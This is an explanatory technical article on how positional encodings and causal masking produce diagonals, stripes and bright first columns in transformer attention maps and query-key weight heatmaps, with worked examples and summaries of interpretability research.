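# Positional encodings as a confound in transformer attention maps and query-key weight heatmaps

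## What attention maps and query-key heatmaps show

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, called tokens, by letting each one draw information from the others. Tokens are words or pieces of words in a text, or small square patches in an image. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models and many image models now use it. Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. For every input, it produces a square table of numbers that measure how much each token draws on each of the others. Researchers who want to know what a trained model does often begin by drawing this table as a heatmap.

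Many of these heatmaps contain regular shapes, such as bright diagonals, evenly spaced stripes or a single bright column. These shapes have two sources that are easy to confuse. Some reflect what the model has learned about words or images. Others come from positional encodings, which give a transformer the order of its tokens, and would appear whatever the text was about.

### One attention head, step by step

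An attention layer contains several heads, which all do the same calculation with different weights. Each token enters each head as a vector $x_i$, a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer), where $i$ is the token's position. In the first layer, this vector comes from a table with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. In later layers, it also contains information from other tokens.

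The head multiplies $x_i$ by three weight matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then takes the dot product of every query with every key and divides by the square root of the vectors' length $d$:

$$\ell_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

This number is the attention logit, or attention score. It is large when the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ point the same way. (Usage varies: some papers reserve "score" for the weights that come out at the end.)

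Models that write text from left to right now apply a causal mask, which sets the logit to minus infinity wherever the key comes later than the query, so that no token can draw on its own future. Models that read a whole sentence or image at once leave the mask out. Finally the softmax function turns each row of logits into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\ell_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(\ell_{im})}$$

The attention map is a heatmap of the weights $a_{ij}$, with query positions as rows and key positions as columns. The weights in each row are nonnegative and sum to 1, and masked cells are exactly 0. The head's output at position $i$ is the average of the value vectors, weighted by row $i$.

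Softmax turns a difference of 2 between two logits into a ratio of about 7.4 between their attention weights, so modest differences in the logits look sharp in the attention map. It also normalizes each row separately, so adding the same constant to every logit in a row doesn't change the map.

### Where the order comes from

In the dot product, $i$ and $j$ serve only as labels. Without a mask or positional encoding, reordering the words of a sentence reorders the logits in the same way but doesn't change their values. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) gives a short proof. Permuting the input permutes the rows of the score table, and each output moves with its token, so the same holds at every later layer. "Dog" would therefore have an identical vector in "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog."

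In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models with unmasked attention to fill in missing words, and the models did far worse without positional encodings. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 4.06 with learned position vectors and 147.18 with no positional encoding.

Three ways of encoding token order matter most here. The original transformer adds to each token vector a fixed vector of sines and cosines computed from the token's position. Models such as BERT and GPT-3 instead add a trained vector for each position. Rotary encoding (RoPE), the usual choice in recent open language models, rotates pairs of query and key dimensions by angles proportional to position and adds nothing to the token vectors.

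The causal mask also carries information about order, since the first token can attend to one token, the second to two, and so on. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proved that masked attention, unlike unmasked attention, is sensitive to order. Haviv and colleagues found that a left-to-right model with 1.3 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 13.10 with no positional encoding and 13.05 with learned position vectors. They conjecture that a model without an encoding in effect counts each token's predecessors. So a language model's attention can have positional structure even without a positional encoding.

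### Five plots that look alike

Papers and blog posts print several kinds of square, striped heatmap. They differ in what their axes represent and in whether drawing them requires running the model on an input.

| Plot | Axes | Input needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map | query positions by key positions, after softmax | yes |
| Logit map | query positions by key positions, before softmax | yes |
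| Similarity matrix of position vectors | positions by positions | no |
| Query and key activations | tokens, heads or layers by vector dimensions | yes |
| Query and key weight matrices, or their product | vector dimensions by vector dimensions | no |

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) writes the attention map as the softmax of $x^\top W_Q^\top W_K x$, where $x$ holds all the token vectors. The query-key matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ is part of the model. It determines how the head matches any two vectors, and it can be plotted without any text. The attention map also depends on $x$, so it exists only for a particular input. A stripe in a weight matrix therefore runs along dimensions of a vector and doesn't correspond to positions in a sentence. In models with rotary encoding, a rotation that depends on the distance between tokens comes between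 the two weight matrices, so the plain product doesn't fully describe how the head matches vectors.

The same caution applies to activations. In *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) fed ten Shakespeare quotations to the language model Gemma 7B and plotted the average size of each rotating pair of query and key dimensions. Their heatmaps have distinct bands, but the horizontal axis is rotation frequency, and neither axis shows tokens.

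Many published attention and logit maps are averages. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023), for example, averages the logits of Llama-2-7B over 256 sentences of 16 tokens each. Averaging blurs patterns that depend on particular words and keeps those that depend on position, so averaged maps show positional structure well but grammar poorly.

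The diagonals in a similarity matrix of position vectors are properties of the encoding alone. Researchers also draw similarity matrices of the token vectors computed when a model runs on an input, and these can have a bright diagonal even if the model has no positional encoding. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, measured how often nearer tokens have more similar vectors than farther ones. In untrained networks with a causal mask and no encoding, on a task of reversing digits, the rate rose from 0.49 (chance) at the input to 0.97 after one layer. Neighbouring tokens average almost the same set of predecessors, which is enough to make their vectors similar.

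### Diagonals and the confound

The offset between two tokens is the query position minus the key position. All cells with the same offset lie on one diagonal of the map. Offset 0 is the main diagonal, where each token attends to itself, and offset 1 is the diagonal just below it, where each token attends to its predecessor. A matrix whose entries are constant along every diagonal is a Toeplitz matrix. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that any quantity that depends only on the offset gives a Toeplitz matrix, so $2N-1$ numbers determine all $N^2$ entries.

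Take the four-word input "tick tock tick tock" and these logits, before any mask:

| query ↓ / key → | tick | tock | tick | tock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tick | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| tock | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| tick | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| tock | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The matrix is Toeplitz, with stripes at every even offset. A head that responds only to position would produce it by giving a logit of 2 at even offsets and 0 at odd ones, whatever the words are. A head that responds only to content would produce the same heatmap on this input by giving 2 to any pair of identical words and 0 to any other pair. If the text is changed to "tick tock tock tick", the positional head's heatmap stays the same. The rows of the word-matching head's heatmap become 2 0 0 2, 0 2 2 0, 0 2 2 0 and 2 0 0 2, so the stripes off the main diagonal disappear.

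A *positional pattern* is structure in a heatmap that remains when the content is replaced but the positions are kept. A *content-driven pattern* changes or moves with the tokens or the image. The confound is that a regular pattern could come from either the tokens' positions or their content, and the heatmap alone is not enough to tell which.

Position and content are harder to tell apart in ordinary text than in the toy example, because they are correlated. Adjectives stand next to their nouns and articles a word or two before them, so a head that always attends to the previous token will often appear to track grammar. Vaswani and colleagues remarked that many heads in the first transformer behaved in ways related to sentence structure. This may well be right, but a few attention maps of real sentences cannot establish it. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and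 colleagues (2026) found heads in current language models whose bright diagonals persist when random prompts replace real text. Position and content can also both influence the same head. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports heads whose attention weights depend strongly on offset but, once the average for each offset is subtracted, are still higher on tokens that end a grammatical unit.

### What the causal mask draws by itself

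Two features of attention maps depend on position even without a positional encoding. The first is the triangular shape created by the causal mask, which sets every cell above the main diagonal to 0. The top left cell is always exactly 1 because the first token can attend only to itself.

Inside the triangle, the rows fade from top to bottom even when all of a head's logits are equal, so that it doesn't distinguish between tokens. In that case, the query at position $i$ spreads its attention evenly over $i$ tokens, and each gets $1/i$, which is 1/2 in row 2, 1/10 in row 10 and 1/100 in row 100. The map is therefore bright in the top left corner and nearly dark at the bottom.

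The fading also disturbs diagonals. With the mask in place, softmax turns the tick-tock logits into the rows (1.00), (0.12, 0.88), (0.47, 0.06, 0.47) and (0.06, 0.44, 0.06, 0.44). The logits were constant along the main diagonal, but the weights run 1.00, 0.88, 0.47, 0.44. An attention map can therefore fail to be Toeplitz even when its logits depend only on the offset. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, attribute this to the softmax denominator, which gains a term with each row. If the logits fall off fast enough with distance, the added terms soon become negligible and the fading levels out.

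They also measured the effect in three rotary models by fitting one free value per offset, then checking how much adding absolute position improved the fit. The improvement was concentrated in roughly the first 25 positions. By comparing runs with and without the mask, they attributed 80% of the improvement in the first five positions to the mask in a Qwen model, 62% in a Llama model and 49% in a Mistral model, and the rest to the token vectors. This split assumes that the two contributions add up, which they treat as approximate.

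### The bright first column

In most large language models, the first column of the attention map is far brighter than any other. Xiao and colleagues named this an attention sink. They argue that the softmax makes the weights in a row sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, so the surplus goes to the first tokens, which nearly all later queries can see. When they dropped the first tokens of a long text from the memory of Llama-2-13B, its perplexity rose from about 5 to above 5,000. Keeping four initial tokens brought it back to 5.40. The meaning of these tokens matters little, since putting four line breaks in their place gave a perplexity of 5.60.

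The fading pattern produced by the causal mask cannot account for the column of high weights at the first token. Over 64 tokens, even attention would give the first token an average weight of about 0.07. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) count a head as having a sink only if that average exceeds 0.3, and 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B meet this threshold on natural text and 91% on random tokens. They then trained small models with six treatments of position, and sinks appeared under all of them, including in 18% of heads with rotary encoding, 33% with learned vectors and 20% with no positional encoding. But in a model with a billion parameters, replacing the softmax with a function that does not force the weights to sum to 1 cut the share of heads with sinks from 45% to 2.5%.

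The evidence is mixed on whether the column is a positional pattern. Language models usually begin their input with a special start marker, and when Ruscio and colleagues moved that marker to position 8, counting from 0, the sink moved with it. When they replaced the marker at the start of the text with a rare word, the sink in Llama-3.2-1B nearly disappeared. They conclude that the sink depends on the token rather than its position. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, left the marker out and still found a first-position sink in 92% of the heads of Llama-3.2-3B, though in only 3% of those of Mistral-7B. Giving the first key the rotation of a later position made little difference. In Llama-2-7B, forcing the sixteenth token to attend only to itself, as the mask forces the first token to do, raised the share of heads with a sink there from under 1% to 84%.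 The start marker and the first token's isolation under the mask both seem to contribute. It is unclear why the first-position results without the marker differ so much between the two sizes of Llama-3.2, since the two experiments also used different inputs and measures.

Sinks can also appear outside the first column. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists sinks on the separator tokens of BERT, which has no causal mask, and on background patches in image models. In these cases, the position of the bright column depends on where the separator or background patch is in the input.

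## How sinusoidal encodings draw diagonals and stripes

The sinusoidal encoding has no trained parts, so most of its effect on a heatmap follows from trigonometry. Vaswani and colleagues give position $i$ a vector $p_i$ of the same length $D$ as the token vector. The entries of $p_i$ come in pairs, a sine and a cosine of the same angle:

$$p_{i,2k} = \sin(\omega_k i), \qquad p_{i,2k+1} = \cos(\omega_k i), \qquad \omega_k = 10000^{-2k/D}$$

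Here $k$ numbers the pairs from 0 to $D/2-1$. The frequency $\omega_k$ is the angle, in radians, by which pair $k$ advances from one position to the next. When $D$ is 512, the frequency falls from 1 for the first pair to about 1/10,000 for the last, so the wavelength grows from $2\pi$ (about 6.3) positions to roughly 60,000.

### The table as a heatmap

Tutorials often plot the table of position vectors, with one row per position and one column per dimension. The columns on the left alternate quickly between light and dark, and those on the right hardly change. With 512 dimensions and 50 positions, only the first 58 of the 256 pairs complete a full cycle. In roughly the last third of the pairs, the sine stays below 0.1 and the cosine stays above 0.99. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, compares this pattern to counting in binary, where the lowest bit flips at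 every step and each higher bit flips less often.

The picture also depends on how the software orders the columns. The formula above alternates sines and cosines, which produces fine vertical stripes in the slow part of the table, where every sine column is near 0 and every cosine column is near 1. *The Illustrated Transformer*, an online guide, originally showed a heatmap of 20 positions that appears to split down the middle, because its code, from the Tensor2Tensor library, puts all the sines in the left half and all the cosines in the right half. The guide added the interleaved version in July 2020. Both layouts contain the same numbers and give the same dot products, because switching between them reorders the entries of every position vector in the same way.

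Long tables, when plotted, can show patterns that aren't in the numbers. erdem.pl's *What is positional encoding?* (2021) plots more than 40,000 positions on a chart 670 pixels high, so each pixel covers about 60 positions. The chart can't show a wave that repeats every six positions, and the post warns that everything to the left of column 24 looks wrong, although the underlying values are correct.

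### Why the dot product gives diagonals

The diagonals appear when one compares position vectors with each other. Take the vectors for positions $i$ and $j$ and multiply them entry by entry. Each pair contributes $\sin(\omega_k i)\sin(\omega_k j) + \cos(\omega_k i)\cos(\omega_k j)$, which is the standard expansion of the cosine of a difference. Summing over the pairs gives

$$p_i \cdot p_j = \sum_{k} \cos\big(\omega_k (i-j)\big)$$

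The dot product of the encodings at positions $i$ and $j$ depends only on the offset $i-j$, so the heatmap of these dot products is a Toeplitz matrix. Every cosine equals 1 at offset 0, so the main diagonal is the brightest, with a constant value of $D/2$. Other bright diagonals appear at offsets where many of the cosines are close to 1.

The derivation needs both the sine and cosine entries of each pair, because the cosine entries cancel a term that the sines would leave. With sines alone, the pair would contribute $\sin(\omega_k i)\sin(\omega_k j)$, which equals $\tfrac12\cos(\omega_k(i-j)) - \tfrac12\cos(\omega_k(i+j))$. The second term depends on the sum of the positions, so it would add stripes across the diagonals and produce a checkerboard.

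Yan, Deng and colleagues (2019) proved the cosine sum in *TENER* and pointed out that the dot product measures how far apart two tokens are but not which comes first, because a cosine has the same value at $+3$ and $-3$. Direction matters for their task, finding names of people, places and organizations in text, because the words before "Inc." are probably part of a company's name and the words after it probably aren't. They also noted that the sum tends to fall with distance, though not steadily.

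### An example with eight dimensions

With $D = 8$ there are four pairs, and the formula gives the frequencies 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The table shows the four cosines and their sum at several offsets.

| Offset | $\cos(\Delta)$ | $\cos(0.1\Delta)$ | $\cos(0.01\Delta)$ | $\cos(0.001\Delta)$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.54 |
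| 3 | −0.990 | 0.955 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.96 |
| 6 | 0.960 | 0.825 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 3.78 |
| 9 | −0.911 | 0.622 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.71 |
| 12 | 0.844 | 0.362 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 3.20 |
| 63 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.998 | 3.79 |

Nearly all the variation at short range comes from the first column. A cosine of frequency 1 repeats every $2\pi \approx 6.28$ positions, so a second bright band appears at 6, the nearest whole offset. This band is brighter than the diagonal next to the main one. The band at 12 is weaker because the second cosine has begun to fall. That cosine has a period of about 62.8, so it peaks again near offset 63, where the band is slightly brighter than the one at 6. Someone who saw these stripes in a text's heatmap might well look for a phrase that recurs every six words.

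The bands are much weaker at the full size of 512 dimensions. The encoding then has 256 closely spaced frequencies, whose peaks mostly fall at different offsets. The sum is 256 at offset 0, about 212 at offset 3, and 188 at both 6 and 7, so the second band is only a short plateau in the decline. The sum also falls slowly and is still near 112 at offset 100, so the heatmap shows a bright diagonal that fades gradually on both sides.

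### Adding a trained query-key matrix

All this concerns the bare dot product, which no attention head computes. The survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) points out that the original transformer doesn't use the cosine sum as its attention score and has to learn to exploit it. A first-layer head compares two position vectors through its query-key matrix $M = W_Q^\top W_K$, so the purely positional part of the logit is $p_i^\top M p_j$, divided by the square root of the key dimension, and the resulting pattern depends on $M$.

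It is easiest to cut $M$ into blocks of two rows and two columns, each linking one frequency on the query side to one on the key side. Take first a block that links a frequency $\omega$ to itself. Any such block splits in exactly one way into two parts:

$$\begin{bmatrix} \alpha & \beta \\ -\beta & \alpha \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} \gamma & \delta \\ \delta & -\gamma \end{bmatrix}$$

The left-hand part is a rotation combined with a change of scale. Multiplying it out between $(\sin\omega i, \cos\omega i)$ and $(\sin\omega j, \cos\omega j)$ gives

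$$\alpha\cos\omega(i-j) + \beta\sin\omega(i-j)$$

which again depends only on the offset and so draws diagonals. The right-hand part gives

$$-\gamma\cos\omega(i+j) + \delta\sin\omega(i+j)$$

A term that depends only on $i+j$ is constant along the heatmap's anti-diagonals, which run from bottom left to top right. In *Translational Equivariance in Kernelizable Attention*, Horn, Shridhar and colleagues (2021) proved that a block of the rotation-like form makes the score independent of absolute position, because the terms in $i+j$ cancel.

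Changing $\beta$ can change which diagonal is brightest. If each block is a rotation by a suitable angle, $M$ turns every position vector into the one $\ell$ places further on. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) gives this matrix for any $\ell$. The logit becomes $\sum_k \cos(\omega_k(i-j-\ell))$, which shifts the whole pattern of bands so that its peak lies at offset $\ell$. With $\ell = 1$, the eight-dimensional example has its maximum of 4 on the previous token and its side band at offset 7. The logit now also depends on direction, so the token before and the token after get different scores. Vaswani and colleagues chose sinusoids partly because they expected such shifts to make attention by relative position easy to learn.

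The remaining blocks link two different frequencies, $\omega_a$ for the query and $\omega_b$ for the key. The same algebra gives waves in $\omega_a i - \omega_b j$ and $\omega_a i + \omega_b j$, which appear as slanted stripes. If $\omega_a = 1$ and $\omega_b = 0.1$, a stripe moves ten columns sideways for each row and looks almost horizontal. In a 512-dimensional model, neighbouring frequencies differ by less than 4%, so a stripe from two neighbours drifts about four columns from a true diagonal over 100 rows, which is too little to notice on a small plot.

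For the positional logits to be Toeplitz at every length, all the blocks that mix frequencies must vanish, and so must every $\gamma$ and $\delta$. That leaves two free numbers per frequency, or 512 in total, compared with the 262,144 entries of $M$. Each head's queries in the original transformer have 64 dimensions, so $M$ has rank at most 64. Each nonzero rotation-like block has rank 2, so one head can combine at most 32 of the 256 frequencies while keeping the logits exactly Toeplitz, and it cannot reproduce the full cosine sum on long inputs. If a head keeps only a few frequencies, its side bands become stronger. With a single frequency $\omega$, they are as bright as the main diagonal and recur every $2\pi/\omega$ positions.

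A fixed sinusoidal encoding can therefore produce diagonals but does not guarantee them. Gu and colleagues assume as a working hypothesis that the position-to-position part of the logits is Toeplitz (constant along each diagonal). For sinusoids, this is true of the bare dot product between encodings. With trained matrices between the encodings, it holds only if training has brought those matrices close to the rotation-like form.

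There is little evidence on how close training brings them. When Yan and colleagues put random matrices between the position vectors, the dependence on distance disappeared and no clear pattern remained. *Position Information in Transformers* (2021), an earlier survey, concludes from this that the query and key projections destroy the useful properties of the encoding, but trained matrices are not random. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, averaged GPT-2's internal vectors at each position over many texts and compared the averages with each other. A few slow waves accounted for 95.4% of the resulting heatmap with a plain dot product and 96.5% with a trained query-key matrix in between, so the heatmap stayed smooth after training. However, GPT-2 learns its position vectors, which are more concentrated on slow waves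 than the original sinusoids are, and a smooth heatmap is not necessarily Toeplitz.

Horn and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from image classifiers. They compared models whose positional blocks had the rotation-like form by design with a model that used ordinary absolute encodings. The training images were all centred. When they shifted pictures of trousers three pixels to the left, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to almost zero, while the constrained model still scored about 80% after a shift of eight pixels. The ordinary model had evidently not learned to ignore absolute position. But the constrained model also kept position out of its value vectors, so the shape of the blocks may not fully explain the difference.

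### The same structure in a weight heatmap

The blocks are also visible in a plot of $M$ itself, where the axes are dimensions, but the pattern there depends on the order in which the sines and cosines are stored. If sines and cosines alternate, a head with purely rotation-like blocks has two-by-two squares along the main diagonal of $M$ and zeros elsewhere. If the sines fill one half of the dimensions and the cosines the other, the same head has its $\alpha$ values on the main diagonal and its $\beta$ values on two further diagonals, each offset from the main diagonal by half the matrix's width.

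A plot of the query weights alone is harder to interpret. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) notes that adding sinusoids only shifts the input and does not change the symmetries of attention. One of these symmetries is that multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix and $W_K$ by its inverse transpose changes no logit. Two models can therefore have very different query heatmaps but the same product $M$ and identical attention.

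### What softmax does to the side bands

Softmax can hide the side bands. Suppose $M$ in the eight-dimensional example is $c$ times the identity matrix and the head divides the dot products by $\sqrt{8}$. With $c = 1$, the logits at offsets 0 and 6 differ by only 0.08, so a token's attention weight on itself is 1.08 times its weight on the token six places back. The attention map has low contrast, but both bands are present. With $c = 10$, the ratio is 2.1. With $c = 50$, it is 46, and the map shows one clean diagonal. The logits have the same bands in the same proportions for every $c$, so a plot of the logits still shows the side bands.

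The effective size of $c$ depends on both training and the division by the square root of the query dimension. Yan and colleagues left out the division because their models did better without it. For 64-dimensional queries, omitting it makes every difference between logits eight times as large. They thought the models did better probably because sharper attention suits a task in which only a few words matter.

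Sharpening rarely narrows the main diagonal to a line one cell wide. Song and Zhong argue that when logits vary smoothly and peak at some position, neighboring positions must also have high logits and will share the attention. If so, smooth position vectors could partly explain why attention often falls on nearby words, whatever those words are.

### When token vectors are much larger

The logits of a real head also contain terms that involve the tokens, and whether the diagonals are visible depends on how large these terms are relative to the positional term. Every sinusoidal position vector has length $\sqrt{D/2}$, which is 16 for 512 dimensions, and training cannot change it, whereas token vectors can be any length. If all the token vectors grow tenfold, the term that matches token with token grows a hundredfold, the terms that match tokens with positions grow tenfold, and the positional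 term does not change. The diagonals are still in the logits, but they are faint compared with the differences between words, and after softmax the attention map mostly follows the words. Vaswani and colleagues multiply the entries of their token table by $\sqrt{512}$, about 22.6, before adding the position vectors, so the balance between the terms depends on how large those entries are.

Speech synthesis engineers ran into this problem early because their models have to align text with a sound recording. *Neural Speech Synthesis with Transformer Network* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) multiplied the position vectors by a single trained number, since text and sound have different scales. *MultiSpeech* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2020) argued that one number cannot suit all speech sounds, because some have vectors so large that they obscure the position, while others have vectors so small that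 the position obscures them. It measured how much of the attention from sound to text lay in a band around the diagonal, where a correct alignment should be. The share was 0.637 when the model simply added the vectors, 0.694 when it first normalized the speech-sound vectors, and only 0.506 with the single trained number, where the position vectors were strongest relative to the rest. Strengthening the position vectors had weakened the diagonal because the model also needs information about which sound it is processing. *MultiSpeech* also includes a training term that rewards attention near the diagonal, and without it the share fell from 0.694 to 0.502.

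## What learned position vectors add to attention maps and weights

BERT and GPT-2 replace the sinusoidal formula with a table of trained numbers. GPT-2's table has 1,024 rows, one per position, and 768 columns. Its entries start out random, and training can change each row separately. Nothing in the design specifies that positions 7 and 8 are adjacent, yet the trained table contains wave patterns. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) plotted GPT-2's averaged internal vectors along their main directions of variation and found that successive positions traced a helix.

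### Why a trained table forms waves

A likely reason is that training texts start at more or less arbitrary points in longer documents, so the word at position 300 relates to the word three places before it in much the same way as the word at position 40 does. If the dot products between position vectors come to reflect this, they depend only on the offset between positions, and the table's similarity matrix is Toeplitz.

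The waves then follow from linear algebra. The position vectors' coordinates along each main direction of variation, listed in order of position, form an eigenvector of the similarity matrix. If the positions lay on a ring, sines and cosines would form a full set of eigenvectors, because shifting a wave by one place changes only its phase.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proved a result of this kind for word vectors. How often two months appear together in text depends mainly on the interval between them, so the vectors for the months form a circle. If co-occurrence decays exponentially with distance, over a range $\sigma$, a wave of frequency $k$ has an amplitude proportional to $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2k^2}$, so the slowest waves have the largest amplitudes. The proof also covers sequences with two ends,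 such as historical years, and *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other symmetries. These results apply to position tables only by analogy, because training shapes the tables through attention scores, not through counts of word pairs.

The waves can also be fast. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) trained a BERT-like model that kept its position vectors apart from its token vectors and gave each head a trained bias for each range of offsets. Two slow waves accounted for 94.1% of the variance in its position table. In an ordinary model that added its position vectors to its token vectors and had the same training data, the top two components accounted for only 23.4% and varied rapidly with position. Mixing position with content may have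 caused the difference. But the ordinary model also had no offset bias, so it had to rely on its position table alone to distinguish each token from its immediate neighbours, which slow waves do badly.

### The average vector at each position

The table describes only the input, so Song and Zhong followed position through the layers using their average vector for each position. In GPT-2, these averages form a smooth spiral in every layer but the last few, where it can collapse. BERT's averages trace a more complicated curve with faster waves.

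| Model | Treatment of position | Estimated rank | Relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | learned vectors | 11.4–11.7 | 0.76–0.84 |
| BERT | learned vectors | 12.5–12.6 | 0.76–0.78 |
| BLOOM | penalty that grows with distance | 10.0–10.2 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Llama 2 | rotary | 8.7–9.4 | 0.07–0.21 |

The estimated rank is the number of directions in which the averages vary by more than noise would explain. All four models have about ten such directions out of 768 or more. The relative norm compares the averages with the full set of vectors, each measured along its own strongest direction of variation. It is much higher in the models with learned position vectors, as expected, since BLOOM and Llama 2 add nothing to their token vectors. The measure ignores all the weaker directions, so a value of 0.84 does not mean that position makes up 84% of a vector.

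On web text, GPT-2's relative norm is 1.00 at the input and still 0.97 after eight layers, then drops to 0.48 after eleven and 0.08 at the output. Positional patterns should therefore be easier to find in its early and middle layers than near the end.

The spiral does not depend much on the kind of text. When Song and Zhong fed GPT-2 code from GitHub, the ten lowest frequencies still accounted for 99.5% of the similarity matrix of its averages. For BERT on the same code, the share was 70.2%. BLOOM had a similar spiral even on random tokens, with a share of 95.6%.

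### From smoothness to a bright diagonal

The positional part often dominates GPT-2's logits, so the complete logit map is also smooth, with the three lowest frequencies accounting for 90% of it. Song and Zhong's argument about smooth logits then implies that a head will attend to nearby tokens if its rows peak on the main diagonal.

Smoothness determines how wide a peak is but not where it lies, so a smooth row could peak at the start of the text. Song and Zhong therefore checked where the positional part of the logits peaks in each of GPT-2's heads. In more than 43% of the heads, it peaks on the main diagonal for over 80% of positions. These heads are most common in the early layers.

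A head can pass this test without comparing the query's position with the key's. The test searches only the cells that the causal mask leaves open, and the main diagonal is the last of these in each row, so a head that simply prefers later positions will pass. Song and Zhong also added the overall mean vector to each position's average because this helped heads pass. The mean can only help through a term that depends on the key's position alone, since the other terms it adds are constant within a row and cannot move the peak.

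A term that depends only on key position can produce diagonals in an attention map. Suppose it raises the logit by 0.5 with each key position. The unmasked logit map then has columns that get brighter towards the right, and no diagonals. After causal masking and softmax, the attention map is nearly Toeplitz, because every query beyond the first few has attention weights of about 0.39 on itself, 0.24 on the previous token and 0.14 on the one before that.

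GPT-2 contains a term like this. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, computed the positional parts of its first-layer attention logits from the weights, without running the model. One part depends only on the key's position and rises steadily with it. This part comes from the bias that GPT-2 adds to every query, which many newer models leave out. Another part depends on the position vectors of both the query and the key. It oscillates and is high for nearby keys. When they added the parts and applied softmax, attention fell on the nearest tokens and the oscillation almost disappeared.

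Kamoda and colleagues compared these predictions with real text for a query at position 500. One head they examined followed the prediction closely, but another did not. They attribute the mismatch to the second head's token-matching scores, which are higher for identical tokens and vary over a much wider range than its positional scores.

The first and last position vectors are unusual. The entries of the first vary far more than those of the others, and after normalization this gives the first token an exceptionally high score, although in longer texts the scores of nearby tokens can exceed it. This is one possible cause of the bright first column. The last vector, for position 1,023 (counting from 0), gives nearly flat scores. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so Kamoda and colleagues suspect that its training never included predicting the token after the last one, which left that vector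 undertrained. The bottom row of a full-length map can therefore look odd for reasons unrelated to the text.

### A model trained on addition

Song and Zhong's counterexample is a small transformer with four layers of four heads, trained on sums of five- to ten-digit numbers written as strings of characters, such as "12345+67890=80235". Its logit maps and the similarity matrix of its average position vectors are full of abrupt breaks. The ten lowest frequencies explain only about half of the similarity matrix, compared with over 99% in GPT-2.

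Moving one position in running text rarely changes much. In a sum, the next character may be a plus sign or a digit with a different place value, and the model has to connect distant characters to add two digits. The comparison suggests that smooth diagonals come from training on language rather than from the transformer itself. The addition model's small size probably doesn't explain its rougher matrix, because Song and Zhong also trained a character-level model of similar size on Shakespeare, and its matrix was much smoother. The ten lowest frequencies of that matrix explained 84% even on Wikipedia text.

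The breaks may not be purely positional. Averaging over many inputs removes content only if any token can occur at any position. In these sums, the plus and equals signs fall within narrow ranges of positions, so the averages there still partly reflect those signs. A second version with rotary encoding, which adds no position vectors, had similar breaks, which suggests that they don't come from the position table alone.

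Both models also failed on shorter numbers. The model with learned position vectors scored above 99% on sums of the lengths it was trained on, but only 32.6% on one-digit sums and about 10% on sums of two to four digits. Song and Zhong think the lack of smoothness is an intrinsic bottleneck for arithmetic. But the model had never seen short sums, so their experiment shows only that the lack of smoothness and the failures occur together.

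### The positional block in a weight heatmap

If about ten directions carry most of the positional information, the query-key matrix $M$ needs only a small block of numbers to match positions with each other. Song and Zhong describe most heads in trained models as

$$M \approx V L V^\top + D + \text{noise}$$

The columns of $V$ are the roughly 20 main directions in which the average position vectors vary. $L$ is a matrix, about 20 by 20, that sets how the head matches those directions. $D$ is diagonal, so it multiplies each coordinate of one token's vector only by the same coordinate of the other's, and its positive entries raise the logit between similar tokens.

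An ordinary heatmap of $M$ shows $D$ as a diagonal line but hides the positional block, because the axes are the model's 768 coordinates and each positional direction is a mixture of many of them. A direction spread evenly over all 768 has entries of about 0.036, so a value of 1 in $L$ adds only about 0.0013 in magnitude to each of the 589,824 cells.

Song and Zhong made the block visible by removing the diagonal, rotating the remaining matrix so that its first axes were the positional directions, and setting small entries to zero. In many heads, most of the remaining large values were in the top left corner. Setting small entries to zero makes the weights look tidier than they are, but it doesn't change where the large values are.

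The diagonal line in this heatmap therefore mainly reflects token matching and is not the source of the positional diagonals in an attention map. Those come from the block that the unrotated heatmap does not show.

A GPT-2 head has 64-dimensional queries and keys, so its $M$ has rank at most 64, whereas a diagonal with no zeros has rank 768. The formula's "noise" term must therefore cancel the diagonal exactly in at least 684 directions, which independent random noise would not do. The formula describes what stands out in the plot and is not a list of separate mechanisms.

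### How closely the scores depend on offset

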